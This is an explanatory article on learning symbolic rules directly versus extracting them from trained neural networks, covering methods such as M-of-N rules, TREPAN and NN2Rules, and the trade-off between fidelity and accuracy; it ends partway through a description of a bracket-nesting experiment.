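# Learning symbolic rules directly, compared with extracting them from a trained neural network

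## What is the difference between extracting rules and learning them?

Machine learning means building programs that improve at a task by processing examples. In a classification task, each example comes with its correct answer, and the program has to supply the answer for new cases, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether a borrower will repay. Neural networks, a common choice for such tasks, consist of many simple numerical units that pass values to one another along weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known answers. Anyone with access to a trained network can inspect its weights, but the network is called a "black box" because a single weight rarely means anything and nobody can read the computation as a set of reasons.

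A rule is an if-then statement whose conditions are named, checkable properties of the input. Post-hoc rule extraction derives rules from a trained neural network, while direct rule learning starts from the data and produces rules that make the predictions themselves. Both methods can produce identical rules, but those rules have different roles in the system that uses them.

### Rules, lists and trees

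A small invented example can show the main forms. A lender records three yes/no features of each applicant: a steady income, low debt, and a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not). Suppose borrowers repay exactly when they have a guarantor or have both a steady income and low debt. The three features allow eight cases, and five are positive, meaning that the borrower repays.

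| Case | Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | no | no |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first four forms below use only these features. The relational rule at the bottom is a different claim about guarantors that the table cannot represent.

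| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | If steady income and low debt, then repaid. |
| Rule set | If (steady income and low debt) or guarantor, then repaid; otherwise not repaid. |
| Decision list | If guarantor, repaid; else if debt not low, not repaid; else if steady income, repaid; else not repaid. |
| Decision tree | Test guarantor: if yes, repaid; if no, test steady income: if no, not repaid; if yes, test low debt: if yes, repaid; if no, not repaid. |
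| Relational rule | For any X and Y: if Y guarantees X's loan and Y has a steady income, then X repays. |

A rule set joins its rules with "or" and the conditions within each rule with "and", a form logicians call disjunctive normal form (DNF). The answer is positive if at least one rule applies. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and two rules can apply at once, as both do in case 8.

In a decision list the order matters, because the first rule that applies gives the answer. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) defines a rule as a pair, a test and a label, and a list as a sequence of such pairs in which the last test is always true, which makes the last pair the default rule. Readers have to keep the earlier tests in mind. Taken alone, the second entry of the loan list ("if debt not low, not repaid") is false, since the borrowers in cases 2 and 6 have high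 debt and repay. It holds only for applicants without a guarantor, and the first entry already covers those with one.

In exchange, the list can use shorter tests. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, showed that lists with at most k conditions per test can express every function that a DNF formula with at most k conditions per rule or a decision tree of depth k can express, as well as some that neither can. The loan example illustrates this advantage: each test in the list has one condition, whereas the rule set needs a rule with two.

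A decision tree sends each input through branching tests to a leaf, which holds the answer. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a rule, and these rules never overlap because every input ends at exactly one leaf. *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences* (2019) notes that letting rules overlap may often give smaller rule sets. In the loan example, the tree's two paths to "repaid" are "guarantor" and "no guarantor and steady income and low debt", which have four conditions in total, while the rule set that allows overlap has three.

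Features don't have to be yes/no. A comparison such as "income above 30,000" turns a number into a statement that is true or false. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) points out that formulas made of such comparisons reduce to propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not".

Relational rules contain variables, such as X and Y, and predicates, which are named properties or relations that a rule can test. For example, "Y guarantees X's loan" relates two people. A table with one row per applicant could include a column for the guarantor's income, but someone would have to think of that column, and every other one like it, before learning began. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that learns relational rules from examples and background knowledge. *Inductive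 Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) gives the example of finding the last element of a list, which takes two rules: B is the last element of A if B is the first element of A and nothing follows it; and B is the last element of A if B is the last element of what remains of A after its first element. The second rule refers to the relation it defines, so the pair works on lists of any length. The paper also estimates that a table would need n³ features to represent addition over n natural numbers, whereas a single relational rule covers all of them.

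### Three routes and a test

On route A, developers train a network, keep it running, and use rules to describe it. Ciatto and colleagues, who surveyed 132 extraction methods, define extraction as a procedure that takes a trained predictor and produces symbolic knowledge reflecting its behaviour "with high fidelity". Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. An auditor might use the rules to find kinds of input that the network gets wrong, or correct answers that rest on an unethical criterion. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) report in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* that the great majority of methods for feedforward networks, in which values flow only from input to output, fit a surrogate, which is a simpler model that learns from the network's outputs instead of the true answers. Of the 81 distinct methods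 they found, 78 describe the network as a whole and three explain individual decisions.

Route B begins in the same way, but the developers then discard the network and run the rules. Ciatto and colleagues also allow for this use, saying that extracted rules may act as an "interpretable replacement" for the network if fidelity is high. One reason to do this is to save computing resources. *Bern2Edge* (2026), for example, derives a compact rule set from a trained network so that the rules can run efficiently on small devices.

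Route C learns rules from the data, without a trained network to imitate. It can still use neural network training methods. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) presents NeurRL, a system that learns rules from time series and from images flattened into sequences. Earlier systems of this kind needed a separate network, already trained on labelled data, to turn raw input into symbols. NeurRL instead clusters similar stretches of input, which requires no labels, and then trains the clustering and the rules together.

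On route A the network makes the predictions, while on routes B and C the rules do. Suppose a lender's network has learned the loan data imperfectly and outputs "repaid" for case 5, an applicant with a steady income, high debt and no guarantor, but the rules extracted from it correctly predict that she won't repay. On route A she gets the loan, and anyone who consults the rules will form a false belief about how the lender treats people like her. On route B the lender follows the rules and refuses her. On route C there is no network to compare the rules with, so they can only be checked against the true answer. The computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou drew a related distinction between extracting rules to understand a network and extracting them to obtain a good model.

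Some systems give a mixed result on this test. NeSyFOLD, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), starts from a trained image network and converts the activity of its kernels (small pattern detectors) into ones and zeros. A rule learner then uses those values to produce rules such as "an image shows a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink". The rules give the final answer, but the network still has to process every image to supply "bed" and "pillow". A user can therefore read why the system chose "bedroom", but not why it detected a bed. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) describes networks in which training pushes the weights to whole numbers, so that the network itself becomes a logical formula. The network and the rules are then a single object, whereas the test assumes two.

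### What running the rules gains, and what learning them gains

Routes B and C both produce a rule set, and a clerk given the loan rules could not tell from them whether they came from a network. Both routes therefore share any benefit of running rules, such as transparency (the written conditions are the ones applied) and determinism (the same input always produces the same output). An argument for route C in particular has to rest on the learning process. Learners on either route can add rules one at a time, but a route B learner checks each rule against the network's outputs, while a route C learner checks it against the true answers.

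*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) comes close to isolating that difference. Both routes used the same rule language and the same evolutionary search, in which 100 candidate rule sets recombined and mutated over 200 generations. Route B scored candidates on their agreement with a small trained network, while route C, which used an existing system called EVOTER, scored them on their agreement with the labels in the data. The researchers ran both routes on three medical datasets (breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes), each divided in three ways, and tested the resulting rules on withheld ordinary patients and on patients with extreme values. This gave eighteen comparisons, each averaged over ten runs.

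Route B was more accurate in fifteen of the eighteen comparisons. Its largest lead was 3.0 percentage points and its largest deficit 1.3. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out errors in the labels, so that the rules do not fit them. In their second experiment, where the search also rewarded rule sets with few conditions, route B led in only eight comparisons and route C in ten, with no gap above 1.5 points. (Three of EVOTER's diabetes figures are identical in the two experiments, perhaps because of a copying error, but the balance is much the same without them.) The network may have been reducing overfitting, the learning of chance patterns in the training data, and rewarding short rule sets may do this about as well. The reward also made the rule sets much shorter. Without it, the average rule set had between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the dataset and the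 route, and few people could follow 197. With it, the average was between 1.5 and 14.

Unlike route C, route B can be used when the training data are gone. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated this situation by feeding random inputs to the network, recording its outputs and evolving rules from those input-output pairs. On ordinary patients, these rules were less accurate than EVOTER's in all nine settings, by up to 6.3 points. But EVOTER had the original data, without which it could not have learned any rules.

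### A short history

Direct learning is the older practice. Researchers were already trying to induce rules in the 1960s, and Cropper and Dumančić single out Ryszard Michalski's 1969 AQ algorithm, which builds up rules until they cover the examples, as a great influence on later inductive logic programming (ILP) systems. Stephen Muggleton founded ILP as a field in 1991. Extraction came later because it requires a trained network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method to 1988, the year of Stephen Gallant's connectionist expert systems, in which a trained network replaced the usual hand-written knowledge base. Many more methods followed in the 1990s, along with a 1995 taxonomy that later surveys still build on and a dedicated workshop at the 1996 NIPS machine-learning conference. Activity then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had fallen, and recovered in recent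 years as the interpretability of networks again became an important research area.

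## How are rules extracted from a trained network?

The 1995 taxonomy sorts extraction methods partly by how much they use the network's internal structure, and most later surveys have kept its three classes. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit inside the network, then combine them into rules from inputs to outputs. Pedagogical methods ignore the internal units and describe only which outputs follow from which inputs. Eclectic methods, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues define them, analyze the internal units but produce rules that connect inputs and outputs directly.

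*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) reports that decompositional rules have higher fidelity, while pedagogical rules are easier to understand. However, the classes are not sharply divided. The paper lists validity interval analysis as pedagogical, although the method works through the network layer by layer to find the range of values each unit can take.

### One unit at a time

A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the simplest case, it outputs 1 (on) if the total exceeds the threshold and 0 (off) otherwise. Suppose a unit has learned the loan example, with a weight of 2 for a steady income, 2 for low debt and 4 for a guarantor, and a threshold of 3.

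The subset method looks for the smallest sets of inputs that are enough to switch the unit on. It starts with single inputs. A guarantor alone gives 4, which exceeds 3, so "if guarantor, then repaid" is a rule. The search can skip every larger set that includes a guarantor, because extra conditions would only lengthen a rule that already holds. A steady income and low debt each give 2, so neither is enough alone. Together they give 4, so "if steady income and low debt, then repaid" is the other rule. No sets remain to check, and the two rules are exactly the loan rule set.

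Negative weights need one more step. Suppose the unit has a fourth input, a recent default, with a weight of −2. The method can treat "no recent default" as a condition worth +2 and raise the threshold from 3 to 5, which leaves every decision unchanged. An applicant with a guarantor then needs any one of the other three conditions, and an applicant without a guarantor needs all three. Adding the fourth input therefore increases the number of rules from two to four.

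The number of rules can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have over a million subsets. If all twenty have equal weights and the unit needs any ten of them to be on, there are 184,756 minimal sets, each a separate rule. Combining layers can multiply the number of rules further. If an output unit needs two hidden units to be on, and each of those has ten rules, describing the output unit in terms of the original inputs can take a hundred rules.

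Hidden units also tend to give graded outputs between 0 and 1, but the subset method treats them as on or off. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, note that several early algorithms make this assumption. They add that in their previous experiments, such algorithms typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

### Counting conditions instead of listing them

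Many of these long rule sets come from units with nearly equal weights. The output of such a unit depends much more on how many inputs are on than on which ones. In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a method that uses this fact to write M-of-N rules, which apply when at least M of N listed conditions hold. The steps can be illustrated with an invented unit that has seven inputs, with weights of 6.1, 5.9, 6.0, 6.2, 5.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and a threshold of 15.

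1. Group similar weights. Here there are five large weights and two small ones.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group, which gives 6.0 for the large weights and 0.2 for the small ones.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect whether the unit switches on. The two small inputs add at most 0.4. With two large inputs on, the total is at most 12.4, which is too low, and with three it is at least 18, which is enough. The small inputs can go.
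4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights held fixed, to make up for the averaging. Suppose that the threshold stays at 15.
5. Write the unit as a rule: it is on if 6.0 times the number of active inputs exceeds 15.
6. Simplify the arithmetic. Since 15 divided by 6 is 2.5, the rule becomes "at least 3 of these 5".

Without an M-of-N rule, the same unit needs ten conjunctions, one for each way of choosing three inputs from five, with thirty conditions in total. The M-of-N rule lists five conditions and a number. For the unit with twenty equal weights, a single "10 of 20" rule replaces 184,756 conjunctions.

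The rules describe the network after averaging, so they can disagree with the original network. The method also depends on the weights falling into groups. Towell and Shavlik developed it for networks whose initial weights came from hand-written rules, so the weights were grouped from the start. Craven's *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996) extended it with soft weight-sharing, a form of training that pulls weights towards a few common values, so that groups can form even if the initial weights aren't grouped.

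### Questioning the network: TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik took the pedagogical approach in TREPAN, an algorithm from the mid-1990s that builds a decision tree by querying the network. They treat extraction as an ordinary learning problem, except that TREPAN can generate new inputs at any time and use the network as an oracle to label them, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of labelled examples.

This helps most in the lower parts of a tree. Each test divides the examples, so a conventional algorithm that starts with 303 patients has about 19 left per branch after four even splits, and it has to choose the next test using only those 19. TREPAN generates random inputs that would pass the tests leading to that point and sends them to the network. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, to choose each test.

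TREPAN generates an input by drawing each feature's value according to how often that value occurs in the training data. It draws the features independently, subject to the constraints set by the tree, so it can produce combinations that no real case would have, such as a young patient with an old patient's test results. The network labels these inputs too, so some of the tree may describe how the network behaves in situations that never arise.

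TREPAN extends its tree wherever this could most increase fidelity to the network, whereas conventional algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. It scores each unfinished branch by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 40% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 10% of them scores 0.04, while one that receives 10% and disagrees on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends the second branch first. This order matters because the user sets a maximum tree size, and the most useful tests should be added before the tree reaches it.

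The tests can be M-of-N expressions. TREPAN finds the best single condition and then tries to improve on it by adding conditions one at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. It stops extending a branch when further queries indicate with enough confidence that nearly all inputs reaching it belong to one class.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets: heart disease (303 patients), votes in the US Congress (435 members), protein-coding regions of DNA (20,000 examples), and promoters (468 examples), which are stretches of DNA that control where the reading of a gene begins. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units, and TREPAN's trees had at most 15 tests. For comparison, they trained two conventional tree learners on the data: C4.5, which tests one feature at a time, and ID2-of-3, which also uses M-of-N tests. The accuracy and fidelity figures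 below are for examples withheld from training.

| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Tests in the TREPAN tree | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
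| Tests in the C4.5 tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Tests in the ID2-of-3 tree | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |

The extracted trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than both kinds of conventional tree, which were learned from the data. Their advantage over the conventional trees was statistically significant on every dataset except promoters. M-of-N tests alone cannot explain this advantage, since ID2-of-3 used them too. The lead over the better of the two conventional trees was large only on heart disease, at 7.2 percentage points, and was half a point on protein coding. The networks also beat the conventional trees on all four datasets, so the experiment covers the situation where imitating a network can help most.

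The claim about readability has weaker support. TREPAN's trees had the fewest tests, but an M-of-N test contains several conditions. TREPAN's promoter tree had 23.8 conditions in total, compared with 11.2 for C4.5's, and its heart disease and voting trees were slightly longer than C4.5's. TREPAN's tree was much shorter only on protein coding, with 36 conditions against 155. Craven and Shavlik used these counts as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not test the trees on readers.

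TREPAN needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any model whose outputs are available. Craven applied it to ensembles (groups of networks whose outputs are combined), a network that predicted exchange rates, and a network that controlled elevators.

### Exact rules and their number

Unlike TREPAN and the M-of-N method, NN2Rules guarantees agreement with the network on every input, but only for one family of networks. Every input feature must be categorical, taking one of a few fixed values, so a number such as age has to be put into bins first. The hidden units must be rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. NN2Rules can also handle the older graded units, but only by approximating them with steps.

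A ReLU outputs either 0 or a weighted sum, so the inputs fall into regions, and within each region the network's output depends on a single weighted sum. Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. The first hidden unit adds 4 for red or 1 for yellow, then 1 for small or 2 for medium or big, and subtracts 5. The second adds 3 for red or 2 for yellow, then 2 for small or 3 for medium or big, and also subtracts 5. The network classifies the tomato as ripe if the two units' outputs add up to at least 1.

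| Tomato | First unit | Second unit | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, medium or big | 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 | 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 | 2 | ripe |
| Red, small | 4 + 1 − 5 = 0 | 3 + 2 − 5 = 0 | 0 | not ripe |
| Yellow, medium or big | 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, output 0 | 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 | 0 | not ripe |
| Yellow, small | 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, output 0 | 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, output 0 | 0 | not ripe |

The network is therefore equivalent to "if red and either medium or big, then ripe".

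With more features, a full table becomes impractical, so NN2Rules looks for partial descriptions that are enough to determine what a unit does. For example, "yellow" switches off the first unit, whatever the size. The algorithm stores each such description with the formula that applies under it. For the next layer, it combines compatible descriptions, adds up their formulas, and repeats the search. When it reaches the output, it keeps the descriptions that lead to a positive answer. Each step holds for all possible inputs, not just a sample, so the finished list has 100% fidelity.

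The algorithm's drawback is that it produces a long list of rules. Lal and Mithal ran it on four public datasets, using small networks with hidden layers of six and three units. They also produced a shorter list by deleting every rule that matched no training example.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Distinct positive inputs in the training data | Rules in the exact list | Rules in the short list | Fidelity of the short list |
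|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

The exact list for adult income has 12,802 rules, too many for anyone to read as an explanation, even though the network it describes has only nine hidden units. The list has about seven times as many rules as the training data have distinct positive cases, so those cases would be easier to memorise, although the rules also cover inputs that never appeared in training.

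Part of this length arises because NN2Rules always mentions the features in the same order without skipping any, which lets it combine descriptions quickly. If the loan features came in the order income, debt, guarantor, then a rule could not say only "if guarantor". It would have to state the income and the debt first. The two loan rules, with three conditions between them, would become four rules with eleven. Lal and Mithal acknowledge the problem and leave finding a better ordering to future work.

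The short lists look like a good compromise on overall fidelity, but they do badly on the network's errors, where an auditor may most want help. On test cases that the network got wrong, the short list agreed with it only 53% of the time for nursery and 54% for cars, whereas the exact list reproduces every error.

### Why there is no quick general method

In 1996 Mostefa Golea showed that, in many cases, extracting rules from a trained network and learning them directly from data are both NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

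Finding the shortest rule set that exactly matches a trained network is NP-hard. A network can represent any list of yes/no constraints, with one hidden unit to check each constraint and an output unit that switches on only if all of them hold. If the constraints contradict one another, the output is never "yes", so the shortest exact rule set for "yes" is empty. A method that always found the shortest rule set quickly could therefore also be used to check quickly whether any list of constraints is consistent, which is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. Finding the smallest rule set that fits a table of labelled examples is hard for a similar reason.

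Finding good rules is therefore still hard in the worst case, even with a trained network, and hardness of this kind gives no reason to prefer extraction to direct learning or the reverse. Particular networks can be easy, as the tomato network is. Practical methods avoid the difficulty by relaxing a requirement. TREPAN does not require the rules to match the network exactly, and NN2Rules does not require the list of rules to be short. Hiroshi Tsukimoto's method from 2000 limits the number of conditions in a rule, which, as Lal and Mithal note, keeps its running time polynomial in the number of inputs.

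### Image networks

The methods so far assume that the inputs have meaningful names. An image network takes in pixels, and a rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 would explain nothing, so researchers write rules about the network's kernels instead. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) approximated the behaviour of kernels across several layers with a logic program. The extracted programs were more accurate when the original network was more accurate, but they lost some information, particularly when the researchers chained the approximations of several layers or rounded the values in the lower layers.

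NeSyFOLD, the system behind the bedroom rule, avoids such a chain by writing rules only about the last layer of kernels. It is closest to the eclectic class because it uses internal units but learns rules from records of their activity instead of calculating them from the weights. The kernels have no names, so the developers label them with words such as "bed" by checking which objects appear in the images that activate each kernel most strongly. If a kernel labelled "bed" also responds to sofas, a rule that uses the label will be easy to read but misleading.

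*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* also covers NeSyViT, which applies the same idea to vision transformers. A transformer is a network that splits its input into a series of pieces (image patches or text fragments) and uses attention layers to pass information between them.

### Language models

Rules are much harder to extract unit by unit from large language models, which are also transformers. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* explains, these models represent more features than they have units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A rule that used such a unit as a condition would have no clear meaning. Researchers therefore often begin by training a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses the activity of many units as a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

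*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes such features in the attention layers with rules about the words in the text. A rule might be that a feature is active when one word follows another at some distance, or that a third word suppresses it. Simple rules approximated some features well, but others could not be described concisely. The rules also describe only parts of a model and fall far short of a rule set that could produce its answers.

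A pedagogical method can ignore the internal units if the task is narrow enough. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, sums and other numerical tasks, recorded its answers, and searched for formulas that reproduced them. For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the search found the correct formula, but the automatic selection chose longer ones with extra terms. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model is mostly right but makes some systematic errors. For counting the ones in a six-digit string, the search did not find the correct formula.

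Each of these searches took 5 to 15 minutes because the software evolves formulas by trial and error. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) instead trains a transformer to do the extraction. The transformer converts the neural networks that control simulated organisms into compact symbolic policies. It is more accurate on average than an evolutionary search and substantially faster.

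Tan and colleagues also replaced multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers in a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with formulas and ran the modified model. The original has 28 of these layers, which process each piece of text separately after attention has gathered information from the other pieces. Each layer takes in and returns 1,536 numbers, too many for a formula search, so the researchers first compressed the inputs to 32 values and the outputs to 8. They then fitted eight formulas per layer and removed the original layer from the computation.

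They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that actually follows. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. The unmodified model scored 10.79. The table shows how much perplexity rose when the researchers replaced layers with formulas. For comparison, it also shows the rise when they compressed the values but kept the original layer, and when they skipped the layer entirely.

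| Layers changed | Rise with formulas | Rise with compression only | Rise with layers skipped | Speed gain with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% |

Compression causes most of the loss, since the formulas do no worse than the original layers when both are given compressed values. Replacing one layer with formulas avoids only about a fifth of the damage that skipping it would cause, and replacing four avoids about a third. These were also the layers whose removal harmed the model least. Replacing the second layer alone raised perplexity by almost 2,000.

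Tan and colleagues state that no comparable open model beats the versions with one to seven replaced layers on both speed and perplexity. Their measurements support this only up to four layers. With five replaced, the model processes about 5,300 tokens (pieces of text) per second, while the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B processes about 6,050 with the same perplexity of 14.21. The comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently, which affects perplexity.

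The variables in the formulas are compressed mixtures of 1,536 internal values, and nobody can tell by reading a sentence whether a given variable is high, so the formulas are not rules. Replacing the layers makes the model somewhat faster and smaller, but hardly easier to read.

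## What does fidelity measure, and where does it fall short?

Fidelity compares extracted rules with the network they came from, while accuracy compares them with the truth. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines each as one minus the probability of a mismatch. For an input x drawn from the test examples, let N(x) be the network's answer, R(x) the rules' answer and h(x) the true answer. Then:

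- fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]
- accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Suppose the lender's network is wrong about case 5 and right about the other seven cases, while the extracted rules are right about all eight. The rules then have an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 87.5%.

Fidelity is undefined for a directly learned rule set because there is no network output N(x) to compare it with. Someone could train a network afterwards and measure the agreement, but low agreement would only show that two models of the same data differ, not which one is wrong.

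Both measures belong to a framework that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in 1995 in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, along with their taxonomy of extraction methods. It has four criteria:

- Fidelity is how well the rules reproduce the network's answers.
- Accuracy is how well the rules predict the true answers for new cases.
- Consistency is whether rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way.
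- Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow the rules, which researchers usually estimate from the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

*Am I Building a White Box Agent* (Bewley, 2020) describes consistency as stability of the rules themselves when the training conditions change. This is stricter than requiring matching predictions, since two quite different rule sets can classify every test example identically.

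### Where the network is wrong

Zhou objects that the framework's first two criteria, fidelity and accuracy, can conflict. Suppose the network gets a test example wrong and a developer can adjust the rules for that example. Making the rules copy the network's answer lowers their accuracy, but making them give the true answer lowers their fidelity. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

Zhou and colleagues published an extraction algorithm in 2003 that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy with one configuration, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy with another. The framework offered no way to choose between them. Other researchers had found that their extracted rules were more accurate than the original networks, and raising the fidelity of those rules to 100% would have lowered their accuracy to that of the networks.

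Zhou's solution is to choose the criteria according to what the rules are for. In rule extraction *using* neural networks (route B), the aim is an accurate model that people can read, and the network is only a tool for getting it, so Zhou drops fidelity. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the aim is to understand the network, as on route A, so Zhou drops accuracy. Rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable in this case because they hide its mistakes. Consistency and comprehensibility remain criteria in both cases.

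Bewley agrees that there is no coherent halfway point between matching the network and matching the truth. In practice the conflict may be small, since it arises only where the network is wrong. If a network is right 99% of the time, the two goals conflict on only 1 input in 100. Zhou's proposal also concerns how to judge finished rules, so developers can still use agreement with a network while searching for rules, as Kodavanti and colleagues did on route B.

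### What fidelity implies about accuracy

With two classes, the network's accuracy a and the rules' fidelity f together limit how accurate the rules can be. Let x be the share of inputs on which the network is right and the rules agree with it. The shares for the other three combinations follow by subtraction.

| | Rules agree with the network | Rules disagree with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | x | a − x |
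| Network wrong | f − x | 1 − a − f + x |

With only two classes, the rules are right whenever they agree with a correct network or disagree with a wrong one. Let a be the network's accuracy, f the rules' fidelity, and x the share of cases where the network is correct and the rules agree with it. The network is wrong and the rules disagree with it in a share 1 − a − f + x of cases, so the rules' accuracy is x + (1 − a − f + x), or 1 − a − f + 2x.

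None of the four shares can be negative, so x cannot exceed a or f. Setting x to the smaller of the two gives the highest possible accuracy, 1 − |a − f|. For the same reason, x cannot be below 0 or below a + f − 1, and setting it to the larger of those gives the lowest possible accuracy, |a + f − 1|.

If a network has 90% accuracy and the rules extracted from it have 95% fidelity, the rules' accuracy must be between 85% and 95%. Out of 1,000 inputs, the network gets 900 right and the rules disagree with it on 50. The rules get 850 right if all 50 disagreements spoil correct answers, and 950 if they all fix errors. If the disagreements fall at random, 45 spoil correct answers and 5 fix errors, so the rules get 860 right. Random errors in imitation therefore tend to put the rules' accuracy near the lower limit.

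TREPAN's results on congressional voting, where the task was to tell two parties apart, illustrate the formula. The network's accuracy was 92.2% and the tree's fidelity was 95.9%, so the tree's accuracy had to lie between 88.1% and 96.3%. It was 90.8%. These three figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 1.35% of the members, and that the tree was wrong and the network right on about 2.75%.

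With more than two classes, the rules and the network can disagree and both be wrong. The upper limit still holds, and the lower limit holds if a + f is at least 1.

When the output is a number instead of a class, researchers often measure agreement by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) used it to compare three models of medical insurance costs: a neural network, a linear model trained on the true costs, and a linear surrogate trained to imitate the network. The surrogate matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, the directly trained linear model 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67, so training a linear model on the costs themselves gave more accurate predictions than training it to imitate the network.

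The directly trained model should score higher, because its fitting procedure looks for the linear formula closest to the true costs. The size of the gap is harder to explain. If Eshbaugh had fitted and tested all three models on one very large sample, these figures would imply that adding a linear correction to the network could raise its score from 0.87 to 0.98, which would be surprising. Eshbaugh reports no error bars for this experiment, so chance or details of the fitting may account for part of the gap.

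### The choice of inputs

Fidelity is an average over a particular set of inputs, so it can change when the inputs do. Even if it stays the same, its practical meaning may change. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The table shows the root mean square errors of both models, which give extra weight to large mistakes, for homes inside and outside that range.

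| Income range | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was much lower for the poorest areas, which would at least warn a user who measured it there. For the richest areas it was about the same as in the middle range, so it did not reveal that the network's error had risen by almost 80% or that the surrogate had become the better predictor.

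The choice of inputs matters even more when a model's outputs affect its later inputs. Bewley cites an earlier experiment in which decision trees imitated car-driving programs. The largest trees chose the same action as the original program on more than 99.9% of withheld test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. The test cases came from situations the original programs had encountered. A tree that steers slightly differently soon reaches situations those programs never encountered, which the fidelity score doesn't cover. Bewley therefore distinguishes fidelity on the situations the original reaches from fidelity on those the imitation reaches, and notes that an investigator may care most about a third set, such as the moments before a crash.

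Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models keep matching their originals on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening partner. The transformers were perfectly accurate on new sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

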